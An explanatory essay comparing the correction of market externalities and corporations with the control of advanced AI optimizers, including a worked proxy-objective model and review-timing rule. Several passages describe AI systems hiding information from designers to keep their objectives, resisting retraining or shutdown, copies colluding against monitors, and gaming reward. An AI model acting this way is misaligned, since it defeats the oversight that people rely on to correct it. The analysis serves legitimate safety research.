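# Where the market externality precedent breaks down for advanced AI optimizers

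## Externalities and what their correction depended on

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Factory smoke is the usual example. The owner pays for coal and labour, and the customer pays for the goods, but people downwind pay for the extra laundry the smoke causes. Economists have studied such costs for about a century, and governments have used taxes, lawsuits and rules to correct them, sometimes successfully.

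The same history now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Developers commonly train an AI system to score well on an objective that doesn't include everything people value. A powerful system may therefore damage whatever its objective leaves out, much as a factory pollutes air that nobody charges for. Some people expect societies to correct this damage the way they corrected market externalities. Whether they can do so depends on what the earlier corrections required.

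### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory sells its product at $105 a ton. Each day, the first ton costs the owner $10 to make, the second $20, the third $30 and so on, as the cheap materials run out and overtime begins. The owner keeps producing as long as the next ton will sell for more than it costs to make. The factory therefore makes ten tons a day, since the tenth costs $100 and the eleventh would cost $110.

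Now let each ton also do $30 of damage to the neighbours, in dirty washing and doctors' bills. With that included, the eighth ton costs $110 and sells for $105, so it is not worth making, and the best output is seven tons. The three extra tons earn the owner $45 and cost the neighbours $90. Between them they are $45 a day poorer than they need be, and the owner has made no error of arithmetic, since the $30 appears nowhere in the factory's books. (The best output is not zero, either. Seven tons still do $210 of damage, and are worth it.)

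### Four ways to close the gap

The oldest remedy in the economics textbooks is a tax. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Pigou described the smoke of large towns as a "heavy uncharged loss on the community", which included damage to buildings and vegetables and the extra artificial light people needed. He saw that changing the contract between owner and customer would not help, because the injured people are not parties to it, but that the state could tax the activity if it chose to. A tax of $30 a ton makes the owner stop at seven tons. Nobody has to go to court, but somebody has to know the right rate, because at $10 the owner would still make nine tons, and at $60 only four. The tax also has to apply to something measurable. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that utilities already meter the electricity and water that data centres use,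 whereas nobody meters how much creative work a model has drawn on or how much the people who made that work lost as a result. Finally, the tax requires an authority willing to levy it.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this way of thinking treats the harm as running in only one direction. Stopping the smoke hurts the owner, so the problem is to avoid the larger harm. If bargaining were free, the parties could solve this themselves. If the owner stops at seven tons, the neighbours gain $90 and the owner loses $45, so both sides are better off if the neighbours pay the owner any amount in between. In Coase's own example, a cattle-raiser's third steer tramples $3 worth of a farmer's crop. The cattle-raiser must either pay $3 in damages or, if the law doesn't require that, forgo the payment of up to $3 that the farmer would offer for the steer's removal. Keeping the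 steer therefore costs $3 more under either rule, and the herd ends up the same size.

Bargaining takes time and money, as Coase went on to explain. People must find out whom to deal with, approach them, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. If the factory's smoke spreads over 900 households, the three extra tons cost each household ten cents a day, and a bargain would gain them only five cents each. Hardly anyone will attend a meeting for that, and each household would rather the others paid. Coase used smoke as the standard example of a nuisance affecting "a vast number of people" and thought direct regulation might well work better there, though he also believed that economists overrated regulation and that doing nothing should remain an option. Bargaining therefore suits cases where the victims are few, know who is harming them, and have either a legal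 right or enough money to make an offer.

Liability lets victims collect damages after they are harmed. Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, so the owner faces the $30 on every ton and again stops at seven. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that most liability law instead uses negligence, under which the injurer pays only for falling below a standard of care that the courts set. An owner who has fitted the required filter then owes nothing for the smoke that still escapes, and so will produce more than is good for the neighbourhood.

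Liability is attractive because it uses what victims know, and victims often notice a harm before any inspector does. But they must be able to trace the harm to a particular source and prove the cause, and the defendant must have assets roughly equal to the harm. Victims must also have enough at stake to sue. In Shavell's example, a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it entirely, but if the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues and nobody takes the precaution. When injurers sometimes escape liability, courts can compensate by raising the damages (fourfold, if only one in four has to pay), but this fails where no victim can ever identify the injurer.

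With direct regulation, an authority orders the filter or caps output at seven tons. It can do so before anyone falls ill, without a plaintiff or a rich defendant, but it needs knowledge. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Even so, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) concluded that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct constraints. Coase worried that officials are fallible and under political pressure. *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019) adds that taxes, quotas and tradable permits all require somebody to first make a political choice about how much the harm matters.

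### From unpriced goods to omitted goods

An optimizer here means any system, such as a firm, a market or an AI, that searches for actions that score highly on some objective. People give it a measurable goal, or proxy objective, that leaves out some of the things they value. These things are called omitted goods. Clean air has a price of zero in a factory's accounts, just as an omitted good has a weight of zero in an AI system's objective. In both cases the optimizer will give up any amount of the omitted good for a slight gain in what its objective measures. A theorem gives conditions under which this reduces the omitted goods to their lowest possible level.

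*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects market externalities to AI alignment through a central theorem of welfare economics. The theorem holds that if markets are perfectly competitive and complete, meaning that people can trade everything, including effects on third parties, then trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield read this as a result about alignment, in which private decisions line up with a measure of social welfare that gives more weight to people who start out with more. Without a market for clean air, the theorem no longer guarantees this result.

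Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI objectives to contracts. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts never do, because drafters cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Designers of AI objectives face much the same obstacles, except that the limits of courts are replaced by the problem that nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into something a machine can learn. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system kept circling the targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors of this sort "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also draw on incentive theory to warn that rewarding the measurable part of a job more strongly can make the unmeasured part worse, as when a school pays teachers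 by test scores and they teach to the test.

In their best-known example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. Its designers never thought of vases, so when one appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases will walk around it, because law and custom fill in the missing term. She knows that her employer could charge her for the breakage or fire her, and she would probably be ashamed of breaking it.

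The taxes, suits and rules described above are part of the same outside structure that leads the worker to avoid the vase. They work on firms because firms consist of people who can lose money, jobs and reputations. A machine has none of these to lose unless somebody builds in an equivalent, so the comparison with the factory begins to weaken here. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on norms from outside the system's own objective, and they treat how to do that as an open research problem.

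A second strain concerns whose goals the system fails to serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In the paper's example, an operator builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and political polarization rises. In one version, he learns of the polarization and carries on, because he has the engagement he wanted and the harm falls on others. This is a failure of social alignment and an ordinary externality, and a tax, a lawsuit or a ban would give him a reason to stop. In the other version, the polarization dismays him. Here direct alignment has failed, and a fine adds little because he already wants a better-behaved system. He may be able to switch this system off, but if he could neither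 correct it nor switch it off, none of the four remedies would affect what it does. Korinek and Balwit therefore hold that rules for operators are enough only when operators obey them and their systems do what the operators intend, and they favour imposing some norms directly on AI systems as well.

### The correction loop

The remedies depend on a correction loop, in which people notice a harm, complain about it, act on it and reduce it. Suppose soot from the factory falls on the neighbours' washing. Somebody notices more of it than last year and traces it to the chimney. The neighbours complain to the owner, then to a newspaper and a councillor. The councillor has some reason to listen and some authority over the owner, and the council passes an order. The owner would rather comply than pay the penalty, so the owner installs the filter. If the soot does not decrease, the neighbours notice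 and complain again.

The response lag is the time from the start of the harm to an effective remedy. In the example, a year of lag wastes about $16,000 and does no further harm as long as soot washes off. The harm from delay is limited here because of four conditions that are easy to overlook when they hold.

The neighbours have political voice, which is the ability of those harmed to make decision-makers act, through votes, protest, courts or the press. This voice is usually backed by leverage, meaning whatever decision-makers lose by ignoring people, such as their taxes, labour, purchases or military service. Decision-makers' good intentions are a poor substitute for political voice. Korinek and Balwit observe that even a perfect altruist who runs an AI system on society's behalf becomes a dictator as soon as society's actual wishes differ from the ones the altruist perceives, unless a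 democratic process supplies a "corrective force".

The harm is also reversible, meaning that stopping its cause undoes the damage soon enough to matter to those harmed. Correction that begins with somebody noticing soot cannot start until soot has fallen, so it can only deal with harms whose first instance people can live through. Taxes and regulation can act earlier, but only if somebody foresees the harm and persuades an authority of it without any victims to point to.

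Correction also depended on harm building up slowly enough for institutions to respond. Councils, courts and inspectors take months or years to act, but smoke damage is gradual enough to allow for that. Korinek and Balwit note that some AI systems, such as those that trade in financial markets, can already have effects almost instantly and anywhere in the world. In 2026, Faivre and Cen wrote that the speed and scale of AI spread its harms faster, while governments struggle to hire the experts that oversight needs. The speed of harm and the speed of response matter together because they determine how much damage occurs before institutions act.

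The last condition is a working feedback channel, meaning any route by which news of a harm reaches those able to stop it, such as measurements, complaints, research or elections. Soot is easy to see, but the effects of an AI system may not be. Korinek and Balwit warn that an operator can be unaware of these effects, have little incentive to look for them, and find them easy to hide. An AI system might also withhold information from its designers, which a chimney cannot do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who regarded this possibility as speculative in 2018, suggest that a system could do so to keep its current objective if it predicts that its designers will rewrite it.

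Advanced AI could remove some of these conditions and not others. Cheap automated analysis might well open new feedback channels, for instance, even while automation took away the leverage workers have through their labour. The effect could also differ between AI systems. People have the time and means to object to a flawed résumé filter, but they may not with a system that resists correction.

The loop did not run well before AI either. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) used fourteen case studies to trace when people were first warned of various hazards and what they did with the information. Looking back on those studies, the agency wrote that clear evidence of danger "was often ignored". According to PreventionWeb's summary of the second volume (2013), decision-makers sidelined warnings until damage to health and the environment could not be avoided,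 some companies hid the evidence, and some scientists played down the risks, at times under pressure from interested parties. Five of the newer cases show the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings, so delay was not inevitable. Because the cases were selected, they cannot be used to estimate how often the loop fails. But since the loop already ran late, it could fail against AI harms that are only somewhat faster, or somewhat harder to undo, than the ones it used to catch.

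## The argument that corporations were kept in check, so AI can be

A large company can do things that no individual could, and it pursues a goal that leaves out much of what people value. Companies have poisoned rivers and sold cigarettes, but none has wiped out humanity or taken control of it. If people have managed to live with corporations, which are powerful and imperfectly aligned optimizers, perhaps they can live with advanced AI too.

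In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) rewrote the usual argument that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe, with corporations in place of AI systems. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) The steps stay almost the same, but the conclusion about corporations looks false, which suggests that the original argument has a false or missing premise.

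### The argument with corporations substituted

The rewritten argument begins with the premise that any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it pushes fairly reliably towards some outcome. One reason is that owners want this, because a company that reliably pursues profit is worth more to them than one that doesn't. Another comes from "coherence arguments", according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and so has a reason to become more consistent. The AI version includes a third reason, that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended. This has no real counterpart for companies, but Grace doesn't think the argument needs it.

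The next claim is that the outcomes these corporations aim for would be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Useful goals that aren't disastrous are supposedly hard to find, because almost any goal gives its holder a reason to gather resources and control, and because human values may be fragile, so a goal that omits one part of them loses nearly all the rest. Goals that are useful for a while but disastrous later are easy to find. The AI version of the argument already used "maximize company revenue" as its example here, so Grace hardly had to change the wording. Even if people agreed on a good goal, they would have no reliable way to give it to a corporation.

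The last premise is that a world full of goal-directed corporations with bad aims would probably end badly for people. A corporation might destroy humanity quickly, through an invention or scheme that no individual could have managed. Or corporations might gradually gain power and resources because they are more capable than the people they compete with.

Grace accepts that this reasoning points to real problems with corporations, but notes that people do not generally expect those problems to kill everyone. Corporations seek power and have their own goals, but those goals overlap with human ones enough that many people are glad corporations exist, and people can keep the problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

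None of this shows that AI will turn out as corporations did. Grace anticipated the replies that people inside corporations can rein them in, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace answered that the argument about AI should then mention these features and explain why AI systems will differ. That demand is fair, and meeting it requires finding out what kept corporations in check and whether the same thing will constrain AI. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but that nobody had shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

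One could also deny that anybody kept corporations in check. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* repeats the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of companies as "slow AIs" and argues that they already pursue profit at human expense, as when fossil fuel companies deny climate change. But this objection concerns a different amount of harm than Grace's argument does. Corporations have met the low standard of not causing extinction, but their record on lesser harms, such as factory soot, is much more mixed. The precedent is therefore better evidence that people will survive AI harms than that those harms will be repaired.

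### What corporations lack

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay from an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that companies differ from a superintelligent machine partly in the kind of work they do well. Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything a single Boeing engineer could design, because thousands of people can each work on a part. Other tasks, such as playing Go, can't be divided like this. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its best Go player to face the world champion, and that player would still have lost. The essay considers corporate strategy more like Go than like airliner design, and notes that companies often act less cleverly than their chief executives.

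Adding people brings diminishing returns on such tasks. Suppose that everyone in a company proposes one plan, that plans score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and that the company always picks the best. With ten people, the best plan will score about 115. With a thousand it will score about 132, and with a million about 149, so the last 999,000 people add only 17 points. This example overstates the benefit, since colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers may not recognize the best one. An AI developer can instead try to raise the average score by building a better planner.

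Companies also have no advantage in speed over the people who work for them. *Are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and finds that companies come closest to the collective kind. Their staff can together engineer a whole phone or run thousands of coffee shops at once, but hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster. A company can therefore do an enormous amount of work at once and still respond slowly. Governments are slow too, but they have often been fast enough to deal with companies.

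Employees' own interests also restrain corporations. An executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of prosecution. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, for example, the company would gain, but the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison. Arbital cites tobacco companies as corporations that have behaved psychopathically, but even their staff would balk at a plan to turn them all into paperclips, as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would do in a standard thought experiment. Large conspiracies also tend to leak, because each additional participant might talk. Identical copies of one AI system might cooperate without leaks.

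Finally, Arbital argues that companies are surrounded by equals, including other companies, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, all of whom think at human speed and are at least as capable as they are. A paperclip maximizer might have no such equals. If one AI project were two months ahead of the next, and its system could improve itself and think very fast, those two months might give it an enormous advantage.

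How much this list proves depends on the AI system. Arbital compares corporations with a machine that already thinks much faster than people, improves itself and wants to kill its opposition. The comparison plainly fails for such a machine, but it may hold up better for an AI system that is somewhat more capable than a person and has many rivals. Grace doubted that self-improvement would be very fast, since feedback loops can run at any speed. She also argued that the fair comparison is between AI systems and people with the best available tools.

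Another reply to Grace applies even if AI systems improve gradually. Developers will keep building stronger systems, because people want harder things done and because competition makes existing tasks harder. For example, winning an election is harder once the other side has an AI system that places its advertisements very well. Corporations have no similar way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small fraction of all people, and as it grows it takes on more people with different aims and spends more on coordinating them. On this view, safe experience with a moderately capable AI system is little evidence that its successors will be safe.

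But people will also get better at controlling AI with experience, and they can use some AI systems to monitor others. The disagreement is therefore about whether control keeps pace with capability, and whether the monitoring systems would side with the ones they monitor, which is more plausible if both are copies of the same model.

### Governments as the comparison

The governments of the United States and China are far larger and more powerful than any corporation. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, governments like these are the better comparison, and their record is less comforting. Governments built nuclear arsenals and apparently came close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people and brought disaster on them. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but new technology could make either possible.

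Corporations may also have a good record partly because governments are strong enough to restrain them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and a strong state would probably act against a company that threatened to become its rival. An AI system more powerful than any government would have no stronger institution to restrain it.

The comparison with governments has its own weakness, because governments are supposed to serve their citizens, while companies mainly serve their owners. Citizens have also had leverage over most governments through their taxes and labour, although some states can manage without much of either.

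### When trial and error fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. In the correction loop, a whole society does much the same. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if trial and error works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't work. It might fail because capabilities jump suddenly and the first design has to be right, or because an AI system behaves well in order to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth is more interested in a more common kind of failure that requires neither a sudden jump nor deception.

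In Wentworth's example, a software executive worried about errors in the company's product starts paying developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase them. Suppose there are 100 faults, each producing one message, and a developer needs eight hours to repair a fault but only one hour to stop the program from reporting it. In a 40-hour week, the developer can repair five faults or silence 40, so silencing pays eight times as much. If the developer silences 40, the dashboard shows 60 errors while customers still suffer from all 100 faults, and the executive no longer knows where to look for the hidden ones. The developers needn't intend to deceive anybody, since the scheme rewards any change that removes messages.

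Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works the same way. In this common training method, people judge an AI system's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they like more frequent. Training removes faults the judges notice but also favours faults they overlook. The system doesn't have to be clever for this to happen, because people consistently overlook some kinds of mistake.

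Wentworth then takes up an objection much like Grace's, that real organizations set up incentives like the executive's all the time and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that organizations do hide problems at every level, often until a disaster exposes them, and that people have survived this only because exterminating the human species is hard with twentieth-century human abilities. Arbital's reply describes checks that worked on companies, whereas Wentworth describes checks that often failed without killing everyone. If Wentworth is right, humanity's survival shows that corporations were weak but is little evidence of how well anyone supervised them.

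Trial and error can also fail because nobody thinks to run the right test. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in their garages. The generator works, and its owner shares the plans. Nobody asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and running the generator as intended wouldn't reveal this. Asking another AI system for warnings may not be enough. A medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder might hear from one adviser that the powder will explode and from another that it is part of a magic ritual, and he wouldn't know enough to tell which was right. A test also helps little if the damage takes decades to appear, as it did with leaded petrol.

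The trouble with this argument is that trial and error can partly succeed. Human feedback might repair nine faults and hide a tenth. Whether that leaves people better off depends on how bad the tenth fault is and whether some other test would catch it. Researchers can also find ways to test a seemingly untestable problem on small examples. If safety requires trial and error to work well enough rather than perfectly, a technique that only partly works could still make the difference.

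A defender of Wentworth can answer that such cases are rare because companies already fix the faults that customers complain about. The dangerous faults that remain would mostly be ones that ordinary trial and error handles badly, so slightly more of it wouldn't help. So far, people have argued about which faults remain mainly from intuition and analogy.

Milton Mueller, who works on public policy at Georgia Tech, takes a much more favourable view of the record. Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) treats general machine intelligence as an illusion that distracts from governing digital technology, and holds that people have recognized and corrected AI misalignments as they arose. The boat-racing system that circled for points fits this view well. Anybody watching could see that it wasn't finishing the race, and it did no lasting damage while its designers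 worked out why.

Cases like that can't settle the dispute with Wentworth, because a misalignment that nobody noticed would not appear on any list of corrections. Wentworth can't count hidden failures either. A better test would be to plant faults in AI systems and see how many the supervisors find.

### Differences of kind and of degree

The replies to Grace show that AI systems could differ from corporations in several ways. Differences in kind, which would leave the old remedies with nothing to act on, matter more than differences of degree, which more inspectors, larger fines or quicker courts would make up for.

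By this test, losing human participation could become a difference of kind. A company that replaces nine tenths of its staff with AI still has a director whom fines and prison can deter, so the difference is still one of degree. The director's position becomes less clear once the AI acts alone. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents their first instructions and then leaves them to gather market data, search patents and write forecasts for investors. If the forecasts turn out to be fraudulent, the agents can't be held liable because they have no legal personhood, and it is difficult to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own.

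The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has relied on the same kind of human check. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law assumed agents had their own duty to obey the law, so employers could not profit by passing harmful work to someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to build an equivalent into AI agents, which would then refuse illegal orders even when obeying would benefit the person giving them.

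Experiments suggest that this refusal will not appear by itself. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) found that machines were far more likely than humans to comply with fully unethical requests to cheat. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The result concerns what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment, because the machines obeyed their users at other people's expense. Using such machines removes the employee who might have refused, but a human is still in charge, and the law can still threaten that person with punishment.

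People who run organizations also have good reason not to hand control to an AI system, since they would be giving up their own power. They might still lose it gradually by approving decisions they understand less and less. An AI system becomes different in kind from a corporation when no human controls what it does and nothing in the system itself makes it refuse harmful actions.

Wentworth's example of hidden harm is a software company, which suggests that corporations and AI differ mostly in degree here. But the executive's scheme corrupts only one feedback channel. Customers can still see the program crash, and a developer can still talk to a journalist. When people train an AI system on their own approval, they similarly make approval a weaker sign that things are going well, and how much this matters depends on what other channels they have. The difference becomes one of kind if the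 system can influence all of those channels, or if people, like the medieval lord, could not recognize the danger even when honestly warned.

Arbital's point about rivals and governments concerns relative power. A regulator can compel a company because the state behind the regulator is stronger than the company. A more powerful AI system would need a stronger regulator, or several working together, which differs from regulating a company only in degree. But if no coalition could overpower the system, regulators could not enforce their orders.

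Speed is also a difference of degree. If the factory in the earlier example ran a thousand times faster, it would do a year's damage in under nine hours. A council that meets once a month could not step in soon enough, but instruments that shut the factory down automatically might. If the response comes too late, the neighbours can still pay a large bill to have soot washed off, but if the damage is permanent, even a slight delay may mean there is nothing left to save.

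## A mathematical model of correcting an optimizer in time

How long people can wait to correct an optimizer depends on how fast it changes the world and how far it can go before it does net harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) includes both quantities in a mathematical model with one human and one robot. The human knows what she wants but can't write all of it down, and the robot can change the world but pursues only what she wrote. The model is far simpler than any real case, but unlike arguments from the history of corporations, it lets readers see exactly which assumptions make correction work.

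### The human, the robot and the budget

A state of the world in this model is a list of numbers, one for each thing the human cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call these things attributes. A utility function turns the list into a single score, and more of any attribute raises the score. Every attribute draws on the same limited resources, so only some states are feasible. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

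The human gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The rest are omitted goods. The robot then moves the world from its starting state through other feasible states, and in the long run it maximizes the proxy. The basic results don't depend on how it gets there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited room, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximize A + B.

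Because of the squares, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising ad revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget of 100, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The best feasible state therefore spreads the budget evenly, with 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20.

### Why omitted goods end at their minimum

By Theorem 1, if the robot settles in some state, every omitted good is at its lower bound there. Suppose that the recommender has settled in a state where well-being is still above its lower bound. Lowering well-being slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy score, because the proxy omits well-being. Spending the freed budget on ad revenue would then raise the proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that the system had already pushed the proxy as high as it would go. The same reasoning applies to every omitted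 good, however much people value it.

The trades can become very bad for the human. With A and B at 7 and C and D at 1, lowering well-being by 0.1 frees only enough of the budget to raise ad revenue by 0.014. The human loses seven times what she gains, but the proxy includes only the gain, just as the factory's books recorded only the sale of the extra ton.

Theorem 1 doesn't establish that the final state is bad, since the omitted goods might matter little. Theorem 2 shows that true utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. The second is that at least one omitted good has a low enough lower bound. Then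 the robot can keep raising the proxy only by lowering something else, and past a certain point the tradeoff is no longer worthwhile. Diminishing returns and some technical requirements are enough to satisfy the compactness condition.

One reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS complained that the paper could seem more general than it was, because its results relied heavily on strong assumptions and most of the theorems amounted to fairly simple intuitions. The reviewer was torn over whether that was a fault. Because of this reliance on assumptions, the model can only show what follows if real AI systems resemble the robot, and can't supply evidence about the systems themselves.

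### The recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the recommender replaces a chronological or random feed, so diversity and well-being are high at first. Let every lower bound be 0, and let the attributes A, B, C and D start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. Their squares add up to 100, and utility is 16. Suppose the system raises A and B together and lowers C and D together, using the whole budget throughout. Distance in the table is the length of the path through the space of the four attributes.

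| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | True utility | Distance travelled | Time at 1 unit a month | Time at 10 units a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0 | start | start |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 6.4 | 6.4 months | 20 days |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 12.9 | 12.9 months | 39 days |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 months | 43 days |

For the first 6.4 units, the proxy works well and the results give nobody reason to complain. After that, every step does harm, although people remain better off than at the start until 12.9 units. In the last short stretch, the proxy rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by almost 1.9.

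If the human reviews the system once a year and it moves one unit a month, her review comes at a distance of 12, just before the net loss begins. Utility is then 17.0, slightly above where it started, but she has lost three quarters of the gain she had at the peak. If the designers make the same mistake but the system moves ten units a month, it passes the peak on day 20 and reaches the end in about 43 days. By the yearly review, it has changed nothing for more than ten months, and no diversity or well-being is left.

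### When a review comes in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human intervene at regular intervals. At each review she sees everything that has happened so far, and she can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This alone guarantees nothing, because between two reviews a robot might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in ad revenue. The only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted good only as far as this serves the proxy. The factory is efficient in this sense, because its owner doesn't burn more coal than it needs.

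With an efficient robot, the human can choose a proxy that is safe near the current state. She needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the recommender example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*), which at the start is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D. By Theorem 3, if she builds the proxy from the most sensitive attributes, there is a region around the current state in which anything the robot does to raise the proxy also raises true utility. This is because the robot is moving resources from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones.

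At (1, 1, 7, 7), A + B is therefore the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and no pair of attributes has the guarantee. At (7, 7, 1, 1), C and D are the most sensitive, so A + B is now the worst pair she could choose. The designers' proxy was right at first, but it became wrong because the system succeeded in increasing A + B.

Proposition 4 turns this into a rule about timing. Between reviews the robot can't travel further than its top speed multiplied by the time between them. A gain is guaranteed at every review as long as

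speed × review interval ≤ safe distance,

where the safe distance is how far the region of Theorem 3 extends around the state at the last review. A robot that works ten times as fast needs ten times as many reviews.

The safe distance from the start in the example is less than 12.9, because that figure holds only if the system changes A and B equally. The system might instead put everything into ad revenue at the expense of well-being and arrive at (7, 1, 7, 1), where utility is back to 16 but the straight-line distance from the start is only 8.5 units. No efficient robot can break even closer to the start than that. The guarantee therefore lasts eight and a half months at one unit a month, or about 26 days at ten. Even at the slower rate, the yearly review that seemed to come just in time could come too late.

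The safe distance also shrinks as the system's state improves. After four and a half months at one unit a month, the system has reached about (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8) and the safe distance is down to 2.6, so the next review has to come within 2.6 months. Reviews should therefore become more frequent as the system approaches the best state. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, recommend the opposite schedule for long tasks such as writing a literature review, with frequent checks early and longer gaps later. They assume that error builds up the same way after every review and that later reviews take more effort because there is more work to inspect. The right schedule depends on whether the danger comes from misunderstanding the human's wishes at the start or from carrying a sound instruction too far.

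Some real intervals are known. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay at an AI company into the time until an automatic monitor flags an AI agent's activity, then until a person looks at the flag, and then until somebody fixes the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged a run within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so most of the delay came after the review began. At Anthropic, people review only a tiny share of agent activity, but almost always do so within a week.

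These intervals can lengthen when speed matters most. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 cases a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost two years, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. Nobody has measured an AI system's speed or safe distance in comparable units, so even with a firm figure for the interval, the rule shows what to worry about but gives no number for any real system.

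### What the guarantee assumes

Two of the model's assumptions match the conditions under which people corrected markets. The first, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state openly, is that the robot must not change the world too quickly for people to react. The factory met this condition because its soot did harm slowly enough that a council could take a year to act and still be in time. The second, which they mention more briefly, is that the robot must not hinder the human when she tries to change its objective.

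In the timing rule, resistance has the same effect as delay. If a company's lobbying delays a new regulation by five years, the interval becomes five years longer, but people may still act in time if the harm is slow enough. If an optimizer can stop anyone from retraining it or switching it off, the interval never ends, and even a very slow one will eventually leave the safe region.

In the model, the human also has advantages that the factory's neighbours lacked. She is both the person harmed and the person in charge, so she never needs political voice. She also sees the whole state of the world at every review, including the community's well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that she can't find the most sensitive attributes without knowing her true utility function, and that if she knew it, she could give it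 to the robot. The reviewer added that the results show, under strong assumptions, that regular intervention is sufficient to avoid the loss, but not that it is necessary. The published abstract claims only that some interactivity is "desirable".

One alternative is to forbid the robot to affect the omitted goods at all. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, at any speed (Proposition 2). But in the recommender example the robot could then do nothing, because the starting state already uses the whole budget. The rule can also backfire in a world that changes by itself. The same reviewer pointed out that a robot that must keep a growing tree at a constant height will have to keep cutting it.

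Combining the two ideas gives the best result in theory. At each review, the human tells the robot to work on only the most and least sensitive attributes and leave the others unchanged. In the example, exchanging diversity for ad revenue moves the state from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), and exchanging well-being for engagement quality then moves it to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. Proposition 5 shows that this method always converges on the best outcome. But the method requires the human to put well-being into the objective, which the designers couldn't do in the first place.

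### Neth's objections

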